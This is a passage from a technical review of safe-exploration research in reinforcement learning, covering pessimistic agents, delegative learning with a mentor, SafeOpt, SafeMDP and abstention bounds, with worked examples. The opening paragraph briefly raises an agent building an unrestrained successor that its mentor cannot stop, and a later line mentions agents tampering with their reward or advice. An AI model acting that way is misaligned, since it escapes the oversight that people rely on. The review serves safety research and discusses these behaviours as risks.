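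Ebtekar and Cohen list several weaknesses. The agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones, so it cannot achieve a result beyond all its mentors if a short program can recognise that result. The mentors must also stay safe in whatever situation the agent has left them, even one they would never have entered. And the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor.

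### Approximations that a computer can run

Nobody can run either agent in its full form. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm searches every possible history 299 steps ahead to plan to within 0.05 of the best value with a discount factor of 0.99. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about 10^270 such histories. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable, because no program can calculate the exact probabilities of a universal prior.

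In the forum post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen suggests replacing the search for the worst case with an adversary, which would look for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes a version for machine learning. The adversary trains a world-model to give the agent low rewards, while keeping the model's error on past data within a set margin of the best model's error. The agent trains in the resulting world. A larger margin makes the agent more pessimistic, so the margin plays the same role as β. Xu and colleagues use much the same principle in their pessimistic reward model.

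Bernardi, Reber, Wache and colleagues (2021), a team that Cohen mentored, describe a simpler approach in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*. Their agent learned a range of estimates for the long-run reward of each action, without a world-model, and judged every action by an estimate from the lower half of its range. They tested it on a small grid with cliffs around the edge, where falling meant a reward of 0 forever. The agent stopped asking for help, did better than its mentor and never fell. However, the mentor was easy to beat because it moved at random while avoiding the cliffs. The grid was also small enough for the agent to learn about each square separately.

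## Asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent eventually does as well as its mentor would from the agent's current situation, but this guarantee doesn't count anything the agent lost in earlier traps. Other researchers have proved bounds that count such losses in full. Kosoy's agent asks a mentor when its hypotheses disagree about whether an action is safe. Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask when its situation is too far from any in which the mentor has shown it what to do.

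### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's agent faces a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. It knows the reward of each state but not where its actions lead. At each step it can choose an action itself or delegate the choice to the mentor. When it delegates, it sees the mentor's action and the next state. The agent starts with N hypotheses that it considers equally likely. Each one pairs a world-model with the policy the mentor would follow in that world, and the true pair must be among them.

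The mentor must be "ε-sane". This means that it never takes an action that reduces the average reward still achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. In every state, it must also have a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A mentor that safely wastes time 90% of the time and takes the best action otherwise is ε-sane for any ε below 10%.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

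1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior and plans to follow the best long-run policy for it.
2. Before each action, the agent checks all the surviving hypotheses. If the mentor might take the action under every one of them, the agent takes it. If the mentor would never take it under even one of them, the agent delegates.
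3. After each step, the agent updates its posterior on the new state and on the mentor's action, if there was one.
4. The agent permanently drops any hypothesis whose posterior has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it was following, then until the interval ends it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates to the mentor when no action passes.

The check judges whether an action is safe by predicting whether the mentor might take it. The mentor is sane under every hypothesis, so any action the mentor might take under a hypothesis is safe if that hypothesis is true. An action that passes under all the surviving hypotheses is therefore safe in reality, as long as the true hypothesis is among them.

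In the two-world example, where either action a or action b leads into a trap, the mentor takes whichever action is safe. Suppose the agent draws the world where a is safe and plans to take a. The mentor would never take a if b were the safe action, so the agent delegates to the mentor. The mentor takes a, which rules out the world where b is safe. The agent then takes a by itself from then on, having lost nothing by asking once.

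Now suppose the mentor takes the good action only 10% of the time and otherwise waits, which earns no reward. Both hypotheses predict the waiting equally well, so the agent learns nothing until it sees the good action, which takes ten requests on average. After that the agent earns 1 point per step, while the mentor would average 0.1. This is why the mentor has to act optimally at least occasionally, and why an agent that always delegates can have linear regret even with a sane mentor.

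#### The price of dropping hypotheses

Without the threshold η, a far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent asking about a harmless action for a very long time. But with the threshold, the agent may drop the true hypothesis. Kosoy shows that for N hypotheses, the probability of this, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.1%, it is at most 0.9%.

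A lower threshold means more requests. When the agent delegates because its hypotheses disagree, hypotheses with a total probability of at least η give the mentor a chance above ε of taking the planned action, and others with at least η give the mentor no chance. The mentor's choice therefore provides, on average, an amount of information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of requests is at most proportional to

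ln N / (ηε),

as long as ε is less than 1 divided by the number of actions. Halving η halves the bound on the risk and doubles the bound on the number of requests.

#### Rates

Kosoy measures regret as a share of the largest possible discounted reward, so it lies between 0 and 1. For a discount factor γ close enough to 1 and a suitable η, this normalised regret is less than a constant times

[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

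where A is the number of actions and t measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost. The number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except with a probability that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. An agent with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which gives the following figures if everything else in the bounds stays fixed.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Regret factor, (1 − γ)^(1/4) | Delegation factor, (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
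|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The delegations become a tiny fraction of the agent's steps, but the other factors are large. With ten hypotheses, five actions, an ε of 10% and a t of 0, the term in square brackets, raised to the power of 1/4, is about 77. Even if the unknown constant is 1, the bound exceeds the maximum possible regret until the agent looks about 35 million steps ahead.

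The regret bound grows a little faster than N to the power of 1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Going from ten hypotheses to 100 multiplies the bound by about 38, and the agent would have to look two million times further ahead to offset the increase. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts about a building give about a million hypotheses. The designers also have to fix γ in advance, because the threshold and the length of the intervals depend on it.

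#### Weaker and stronger demands on the mentor

The method can work with a mediocre mentor because the agent sees the rewards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier post by Kosoy, compares it with a version in which only the mentor sees the rewards. That version required the mentor to be more likely to take the optimal action than any other.

The sanity condition is hard for a mentor to meet once a disaster is under way. Suppose a gas leak carries a 0.1% chance of an explosion at every step. Any delay reduces the achievable long-run reward, so a sane mentor would have to stop the leak in the best possible way. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, another of Kosoy's posts, requires the mentor to be sane only in safe states and allows a limited rate of loss in dangerous ones. A mentor who needs 5,000 steps to find the right valve has less than a 1% chance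 of finding it before an explosion, but an agent that learns enough from the mentor to need only 50 steps has a 95% chance. The post proves that in some such cases the agent prevents the catastrophe with a probability close to 1, although the mentor alone would fail with a probability close to 1.

According to *New paper* (2019), a summary by MIRI, where Kosoy was a research associate, the method also keeps the agent from tampering with its reward or the mentor's advice, given certain assumptions. A state where someone has tampered with either counts as a trap, and a sane mentor doesn't enter it. The method protects against harmful changes the agent might make to itself in the same way.

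The guarantee depends on the number of states being finite. Suppose an apprentice practises either carpentry or plumbing each day and chooses when to start work. Only one of the trades is in demand. The work lasts as long as the training did, and it pays in proportion to the share of training days spent on the right trade. A mentor who picks the trade by tossing a coin each morning loses only about one day's pay with each wrong choice, so no single choice looks like a trap. But the mentor behaves the same whichever trade is in demand, so the apprentice finds out which it is only from the pay, after the training is over. The loss builds up over many small steps, and a finite set of states cannot record the length of a training period that has no upper limit.

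### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

A finite list of states or hypotheses is unrealistic for a robot in a real home, so the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues does without both the finite states and the Bayesian posterior. It also simplifies the goal. At each step t the agent sees a situation x and takes an action y, and the payoff μ_t(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. A catastrophe can be any irreparable harm. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is

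(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs),

with both products taken over the same situations.

The usual standard of sublinear regret is too weak for this goal. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, its chance of surviving them all is about 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero. The agent never observes its payoffs, because it sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely one was.

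#### Local generalization

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: an action that the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe as the right action in a similar one. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x. Then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′),

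where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.1 per metre, borrowing the mentor's action from a spot 20 centimetres away adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

Distance here doesn't have to be physical. Plaut compares two X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the designers would need an encoding that puts them far apart, because one that keeps them close would make L large. Suppose a robot's camera images of a rug and a stairwell have codes that differ by 0.01. Rolling forward is right on the rug but fatal at the stairwell, so L must be at least 100, and the bounds on regret become 100 times weaker than with an L of 1.

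#### Why similarity is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, an agent's worst-case regret tends to 1 if its number of requests for help grows more slowly than T. This means that in some environment the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

In their proof, each situation is a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. They divide the range into f equal sections. In each section, one action is always safe, while the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the always-safe action can change from section to section in any pattern. Asking the mentor in one section therefore reveals nothing about the next.

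For example, suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 1,000 requests in a million steps, with 10,000 sections. It makes no requests in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and each wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving all of them is about 0.001%. If there were more sections, each would be narrower, so each mistake would be less dangerous. With a million sections, the agent would survive about 88% of the time even if it guessed at every step.

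#### An algorithm for learnable mentors

The proof relies on a mentor whose policy can switch thousands of times in an arbitrary pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version of the assumption limits the class's Littlestone dimension, which for a choice between two actions is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The other version limits the class's VC dimension and also requires the situations to be random enough that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The number d is whichever dimension applies.

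The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a distance check. The learner keeps a weight for each policy in the class, or for a finite sample that approximates the class. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. At other steps it draws a policy according to the weights, and this policy proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is more than a distance r away, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

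Suppose a robot is 52 centimetres from the top of a staircase and the learner proposes rolling forward. The nearest recorded case of the mentor rolling forward is at 60 centimetres, a difference of 8 centimetres. If r is 10 centimetres, the robot rolls forward, and if r is 5, it asks the mentor. A record of the mentor turning round at 50 centimetres would not help, because turning round is a different action.

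The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the cost of each one to L · r. The total added risk is at most the product of the two. Plaut and colleagues choose r so that it shrinks as T grows, and they obtain

regret of order (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T, and

requests of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ).

Here n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and D is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. When the Littlestone dimension is finite, σ has no effect. The basic theorem covers two actions, and the paper extends it to more by having the agent learn a separate yes-or-no rule for each action.

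### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might do nothing useful. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the method to Markov decision processes with irreversible moves, infinitely many states and no restarts. They define regret as the difference between the expected total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each acts separately from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches states where rewards stay high and the agent gets stuck where they stay low, the agent's regret grows with every later step.

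Local generalization now has to apply to the next state. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a similar state, the probability of any set of next states may change by at most L times the distance between the two states. The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The following example uses a million steps, two actions, an L of 1 and a class with a Littlestone dimension of 5.

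The first reduction starts with a learner that sees the mentor's choice after every step and makes at most five mistakes. If it sees the choice at only about 50,000 randomly selected steps out of a million, the bound on its expected mistakes rises by a factor of 20, to 100.

The second reduction adds the distance check. With r set to 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most 0.1. The check causes extra requests in proportion to the number of actions times (D/r)ⁿ. With D equal to 1, this product is 2,000 for one dimension and two million for two dimensions. Two million is more than the number of steps, so the designers would have to accept a larger r in the two-dimensional case.

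The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the bound on added risk holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore use payoffs that measure how much the agent's next states differ from those the mentor's action would have produced. A total difference of 0.1 over a million steps reduces later reward by at most about 100,000 points. The 100 mistakes immediately lose at most another 100 points, so the agent loses at most about 10% of the largest possible reward.

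The final bounds are

regret of order L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ), and

requests of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ),

where Dⁿ is now an average and the term 1/σ disappears if the Littlestone dimension is finite. Both are sublinear, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a request approach zero. For the simpler goal of avoiding catastrophe, the 2025 paper gives an added risk of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from the other factors. Compared with the 2024 version, the agent asks less often, but its risk falls more slowly. These are the powers of T for a million steps, without constants and other factors.

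| Version | Dimensions | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2024 | 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 2025 | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2025 | 10 | 0.53 | 53% |

With ten dimensions, the 2025 agent would need 10^22 steps to bring its requests for help down to 10% of steps. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as only barely sublinear when the number of dimensions is large. The agent has to ask for help in almost every part of the space because it learns only from its requests. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of examples recorded before deployment could make many of these requests unnecessary.

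### What the guarantees assume

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Follows any fixed policy |
| Benchmark | The best possible policy | The mentor's policy |
| Hypotheses | A finite list that includes the true world and the mentor's policy in it | A known, learnable class that includes the mentor's policy |
| States | Finitely many, with no measure of similarity | Infinitely many, with exact distances between them |
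| Rewards | The agent knows them | The agent doesn't use them |

Kosoy's agent can do much better than its mentor because it knows the rewards and has a complete model of the world under each hypothesis. The other agent needs no world-model, but it only learns to copy the mentor. If the mentor is safe and slow, an agent that is also safe and slow satisfies the guarantee.

Both methods still assume a form of realizability. It is easier to believe that a class of policies contains the mentor's than that a list of possible worlds is complete, but a person who acts differently when tired may not follow any fixed policy. Searching the class can also take a lot of computation. With a VC dimension of 5 and a million steps, the 2025 algorithm may have to keep weights for as many as 10^38 policies. Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use.

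The agent doesn't have to know L or the encoding, but it must measure exactly how far its situation is from those on record, which is harder to justify. This would require a perfect detector of distribution shift, which nobody has built. Plaut considers it an open question whether the usual detectors measure similarity in a suitable sense at all. Dropping the assumption altogether would not work, because any departure from the mentor's exact choice could then be fatal and the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even when the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are random.

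### Mentors who err, answer late or miss a danger

Kosoy's agent is very sensitive to small errors by the mentor, because an action passes the safety check if the mentor has any chance of taking it. In the two-worlds example, if the mentor has a one-in-a-billion chance of picking the wrong action by accident, both actions pass under both hypotheses. The agent then picks one of the worlds at random and acts as if it were the real one, without asking, so it has a 50% chance of falling into the trap. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a mentor isn't sane, but no human mentor could promise an error rate of exactly zero. A check that required a higher probability would block the wrong action, but it would need a new proof.

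The bounds in Plaut and colleagues' work still hold when the mentor makes mistakes, but they guarantee only that the agent will be almost as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the period, the agent is guaranteed a chance only slightly below 60%. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

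A learner that trusts a bad expert can do worse than one with no expert. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations of learners that start with data from an unreliable expert. In the worst case, experts who were mistaken at random gave no benefit. Adversarial experts who rarely showed the right choice left the learner with higher regret than it had without expert data, because it inferred from their data that it was in a different world.

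The agent might instead learn to correct the mentor's answers. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a learner pays for experts' answers and learns a separate correction for each expert. The bound on its regret includes the errors it makes while learning these corrections. Allowing such errors is reasonable when the agent can recover from them, but near a trap, one uncorrected answer could cause a disaster.

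In these models, the mentor always answers within the same step, so the theorems don't cover the risk or the lost reward while the agent waits for an answer. Suppose a robot makes one decision per second and asks for help with 5% of them. It makes three requests a minute, so a mentor who takes 20 seconds over each can serve only one robot. Plaut accepts that asking may become unworkable at some ratio of agents to supervisors, and argues that people should not deploy agents in high-stakes work if they cannot at least partly supervise them. He also expects commercial pressure to deploy them anyway.

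As with the pessimistic agent, the mentor only has to act safely and doesn't have to spot dangerous plans. But acting safely is harder in a situation the agent has created than in familiar surroundings. Suppose a robot has rewired half of a building's heating system and then asks which cable to connect next. A caretaker who would never have started the job may not know which choice is safe. Kosoy's definition requires the mentor to be sane in every state, including this one, and the guarantee fails if the caretaker guesses wrong. The agent could explain each stage before starting it, so that the caretaker can follow the work or refuse to go on. The caretaker would then have to judge the explanations, though, and a persuasive one might hide a danger.

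## Exploring outward from a region known to be safe

A mentor may answer too slowly, and some tasks have no mentor. An agent can still learn without disaster if it starts somewhere known to be safe and danger increases only gradually as it moves away. Plaut and colleagues use similarity to apply a mentor's advice in new situations. The methods in this section use similarity to extend the agent's own measurements, so a good result at one point is evidence about nearby points.

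### Certifying one neighbour at a time

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, a method for choosing among settings such as doses or speeds. Each setting x has an unknown score f(x), and the agent must never try a setting whose score is below a threshold h. It begins with a seed set, which contains at least one setting known to be safe. It also knows a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the score can change:

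|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

The agent's measurements are noisy, so it calculates a range that very probably contains the true score of each setting. If ℓ(x) is the bottom of that range, the agent certifies a new setting x′ as safe when

ℓ(x) − L · (distance between x and x′) ≥ h

for some x it has already certified.

Suppose a cleaning robot must find out how fast it can take a corner. The robot tips over if its stability score falls below 0. The true score is 6 at a speed of 0.5 metres per second and falls by 4 points for each extra metre per second. The robot knows only that 0.5 metres per second is safe, that L is 10, and that a measurement may be wrong by up to 1 point. To keep the arithmetic simple, every measurement in the table happens to be exact.

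| Speed tested (m/s) | Measured score | Lowest plausible score | Certified up to (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.48 |
| 1.48 | 2.08 | 1.08 | 1.59 |

After the first test, the score at 0.5 is at least 5. Even if it fell at the maximum rate of 10 points per unit of speed, it would not reach 0 before a speed of 1.0, so the robot can safely test 1.0 next. The steps then get shorter, and the tested speeds approach 1.75, where the lowest plausible score is 0. The robot would actually be safe up to 2.0. If it repeated its measurements until the error was 0.1, it could get to almost 1.98.

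Of the settings certified as safe, SafeOpt considers only those that might be the best so far and those where a good result might allow it to certify new ones. It then tests the one whose score is most uncertain. In the original version, the same function, f, measures both reward and safety, but later versions often separate the two.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never tries an unsafe setting. After a finite number of trials, it also finds a setting within ε of the best one it could have certified from the seed set. They do not compare this setting with the best one overall, because a safe learner may be unable to reach that one.

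In one test of SafeOpt, which used film ratings, a recommendation was safe if the user rated it above the average of all ratings. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions, including *Star Wars* and *Stargate*, were all safe. A standard algorithm without the safety rule made an unsafe fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. A second test used data on how rats with spinal injuries responded to electrical stimulation. In both tests, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices, while the standard algorithm soon made one.

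### Getting there and back

A robot moving through a building cannot jump to any place it has certified. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to such cases. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, approves a new state only if it passes three checks:

- The state's score is high enough, by the same rule as in SafeOpt.
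- The agent can reach the state from one it has already approved.
- The agent can get back to the approved states by a path on which every state has a high enough score.

A loading bay might sit below a kerb that the cleaning robot can drive down but not up. The floor of the bay is safe, but the robot may not enter until it has certified another way out, such as a ramp. Without the return check, it could get stuck there, undamaged but unable to do its work. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) also points out that a state can be safe now and still lead to a violation later. For example, a car travelling at full speed five metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but it cannot stop in time.

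Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on real maps of Mars. The rover started on flat ground near a crater that it could enter but not leave. It could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the researchers set the limit at 25° to leave a margin. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck. Another version checked for a way back but ignored the slopes, crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. The researchers had to tune the model to this terrain and used narrower error margins than their theorem requires, so the theorem does not cover these runs.

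SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for random movement, such as a skid. A state passes its return check if some action has a chance of bringing the robot closer to the approved states and no chance of taking it outside the states with high enough scores. The algorithm removes the states that fail and rechecks the rest, because some may have passed only by relying on a state that has been removed. From any state that remains, the robot will return to the approved states with probability 1, although this may take a long time.

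A square beside the stairwell fails, even if its floor is firm, if every move from it could end in a skid over the edge. The robot still has to know the probability of each skid in advance. In the version for continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop the return check because complicated sets of states are too difficult to track. The robot in that version tries to avoid unsafe states but has no guarantee that it can finish its task.

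### Committing to a trained policy or abstaining

SafeOpt and SafeMDP stay safe by acting only where they have evidence of safety. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has to accept some risk to learn anything. The agent starts with a trained policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it sees a situation and either commits, meaning it follows this policy, or abstains. If it abstains, it always earns 0 and learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

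Committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The agent measures how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a central point that represents the training conditions. It knows that committing at the centre earns more than 0, but not how much more, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. SafeOpt's rule would therefore certify nothing beyond the centre as safe, but at a distance R the agent can lose no more than L · R.

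The algorithm uses this limit to decide how far from the centre the agent may experiment. For a run of T steps, the radius is ln T, and the agent always abstains beyond it. The algorithm divides the space inside into small boxes. The agent commits in each box until the average reward there, plus a margin for error, is below 0, after which it always abstains there. Inside the radius, the agent therefore keeps acting until it has evidence of harm, whereas SafeOpt requires evidence of safety before it acts.

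The radius is 6.9 for a run of a thousand steps and 13.8 for a run of a million. It grows with the planned length of the run but not with the agent's evidence, even after a long series of good results. If L is 1, an agent that will run for a million steps accepts a possible loss of about 14 points in one step, which is negligible when spread over the whole run.

#### Why the agent needs a limit, and when one cannot help

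Many standard algorithms start by trying each option once. Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected loss from the first commitment can then be infinite. This happens if very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the centre is infinite, and the reward for committing falls steadily with distance.

The second result is that caution cannot help if every situation is far from the centre. Suppose there are T situations, all at distance T. Committing might earn 1 point each time, or it might lose about L · T points each time. Abstaining throughout forgoes T points in the first case, and a single commitment loses about L · T in the second. As in the two-world example, the agent cannot tell the cases apart until it commits, so its regret is linear in T in at least one of them.

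#### The regret bound

Regret here is measured against an agent that makes the better choice in every situation. For situations with n dimensions, Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the cost of abstaining outside the radius. The bound holds under these conditions:

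- The situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The reward for committing is Lipschitz, never exceeds 1, and is positive at the centre.
- The noise is independent from step to step, averages zero and rarely takes extreme values.
- Abstaining always earns exactly 0.
- The agent knows L, σ² and T, and can measure distances from the centre.

The agent doesn't need to know T if it restarts with a plan twice as long each time, but the other conditions are harder to relax. For any fixed distribution, both terms grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. This can take a very long time. If L + σ² equals 1 and the unknown constant is left out, the first term exceeds T until about 25 million steps in one dimension and about 10^20 steps in two.

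The second term depends on how often the agent meets very unfamiliar situations. If situations follow a bell curve, the term soon vanishes. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, about 4.6% of situations fall outside the radius in a run of a million steps, and 2.3% in a run of a trillion.

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one dimension and up to 500,000 steps. When the reward fell steadily with distance and the situations followed a Cauchy distribution, a standard algorithm suffered enormous losses, while the cautious one learned where to commit. When the situations followed a bell curve, the standard algorithm also did well, because extreme situations were rare. The simulations used only two simple reward functions, so they illustrate the theorem but are weak evidence about real tasks.

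Because the situations are independent, committing now does not affect later ones. The model therefore has no traps, and all the harm from an action has to appear in that step's reward. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is absolutely irreparable, since a long enough run would make up for it. If a crash destroys the robot, the designers would have to include in the loss all the reward it can no longer earn. The guarantee then depends on L being small enough that no such crash can happen within the radius.

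### When danger rises faster than expected

These methods fail when danger is sudden, as at a stairwell. Suppose the cleaning robot measures the height of the floor beneath it and can survive a drop of 3 centimetres. The floor is level up to the edge, then falls 3 metres within a centimetre. A correct L would have to be 300 metres per metre, so even with a perfect reading on level floor, the robot could certify only the next tenth of a millimetre as safe. With any ordinary value of L, the robot would certify the edge as safe and drive over it.

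An L that is slightly too low can also be fatal. If the robot testing its cornering speed had used 2 instead of 10, it would have certified speeds up to 3.0 metres per second after its first measurement, although the true score at 3.0 is −4. The robot can't rule out such an error by collecting data. Even error-free measurements at 0.5 and 1.0 would show only that L is at least 4, and the score might fall much faster at a speed it has not tried. An L that is too high is safe but slows progress. If the robot could change its speed only in steps of 0.1, it would stop at 1.6 with an L of 10 and at 1.3 with an L of 20.

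SafeOpt calculates its error margins with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score and an error margin for each setting from the measurements so far. These margins are valid only if the agent also has an upper limit on the score function's norm, a model-specific measure of how complicated the function is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive such a limit from what they know about a machine. Their experiments confirm that too low a limit leads to many safety violations.

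They also found that practically every implementation had replaced the margins in the theorem with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, which removes the guarantee. The reason is that the formula Sui and colleagues use gives very wide margins. After 100 trials with a 5% permitted chance of failure, the margin is more than 360 standard deviations even for a very simple function. Better formulas now exist, and Fiedler and colleagues report that one gives margins only slightly wider than the rule of thumb.

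Their own method, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to choose what to test. For safety, it relies on L and a known limit on measurement error, as in the cornering example. Engineers can sometimes get both from physics or a detailed simulation. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have used a method of this kind to tune a car's steering.

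Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, apply the same idea to moving agents, with the reach and return checks. They estimate each state's score by averaging nearby measurements, which is much faster than using a Gaussian process but needs more measurements. On a map of Mars, their simulated rover made no unsafe moves and finished exploring in 0.8 seconds of computing time, while an earlier method made one unsafe move and took 10.7 seconds. They report 1,979 certified states against the earlier method's 674, but these counts are hard to interpret because the map had only 1,600 squares.

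Other researchers try to learn the missing numbers. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) sets the error margins differently. Murali and colleagues say this method needs weaker assumptions about smoothness and noise, but it still has to start from settings known to be safe.

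### Safe regions beyond a barrier

Even with the correct Lipschitz constant L, the agent may never find the best option. *BOATS* (2024), on controlling unstable combustion, gives an example in which settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 are safe. The best setting is 14, but SafeOpt starts in the lower region and never reaches it. If SafeOpt can certify a distant setting from a measurement, it can also certify every setting in between, because those are closer to the measured one. It therefore can't certify anything beyond an unsafe stretch. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) makes this point about all methods that rely only on a Lipschitz constant.

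A Gaussian process can sometimes predict that a setting beyond an unsafe region is safe without having to certify the settings in between, and *Transductive Active Learning* demonstrates this in a small test. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) uses data from a related task, and its learner found separate safe regions that methods without such data missed. Both approaches depend on the model being right about a region the agent has never visited. They also help only when the agent can switch directly to a distant setting, which a rover can't do because it has to drive through the unsafe ground in between.

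### When there is nowhere safe to retreat to

All of these methods need something safe to fall back on. SafeMDP can start from a single state as long as the agent can stay there, and Liaw and Plaut's agent can always abstain. Plaut counts following any policy known to be safe as abstaining, but a car in the fast lane may have no such policy. If both committing and abstaining could lead to unlimited losses in an unfamiliar situation, the agent would again face the two-world problem, and an exploration radius wouldn't protect it.

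Some recent work no longer assumes that the agent knows how its environment responds, but relies even more on a backup policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the agent learns how the environment responds as it acts. It follows its new policy only while the backup policy would still be likely enough to return it to a safe region within a fixed number of steps. The permitted risks add up, so for a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, the average per step can be only 0.001%. The safety proof assumes that the backup policy keeps the agent in the safe region once it gets there.

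In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent also switches back to an earlier, cautious policy while it is learning how its environment works. At first it may reject even the actions of a perfectly safe policy because it can't yet predict their results well enough. It will then use the fallback more often than necessary, and if the fallback carries even a small risk, that risk adds up with each use.

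## Imitating a trusted person and staying close to that behaviour

An agent with no safe region to retreat to may still be able to imitate a person who does its job safely. People can seldom write down their own policy, so the agent has to learn to imitate them from examples. The imitation may fail in situations that the examples don't cover.

An imitator's small errors can lead to many more. Suppose a learner copies a driver and picks the wrong action on 0.1% of the steps that the driver would meet. On a journey of 100 steps, it has nearly a 10% chance of making a mistake, and the first mistake may put the car somewhere the driver never goes. The learner may then err at every remaining step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that earlier theorems on imitation all covered environments that restart, which undoes the damage from past mistakes.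 A sales representative who emails potential clients has no such restart, because a bad email can permanently affect the relationship with a client.

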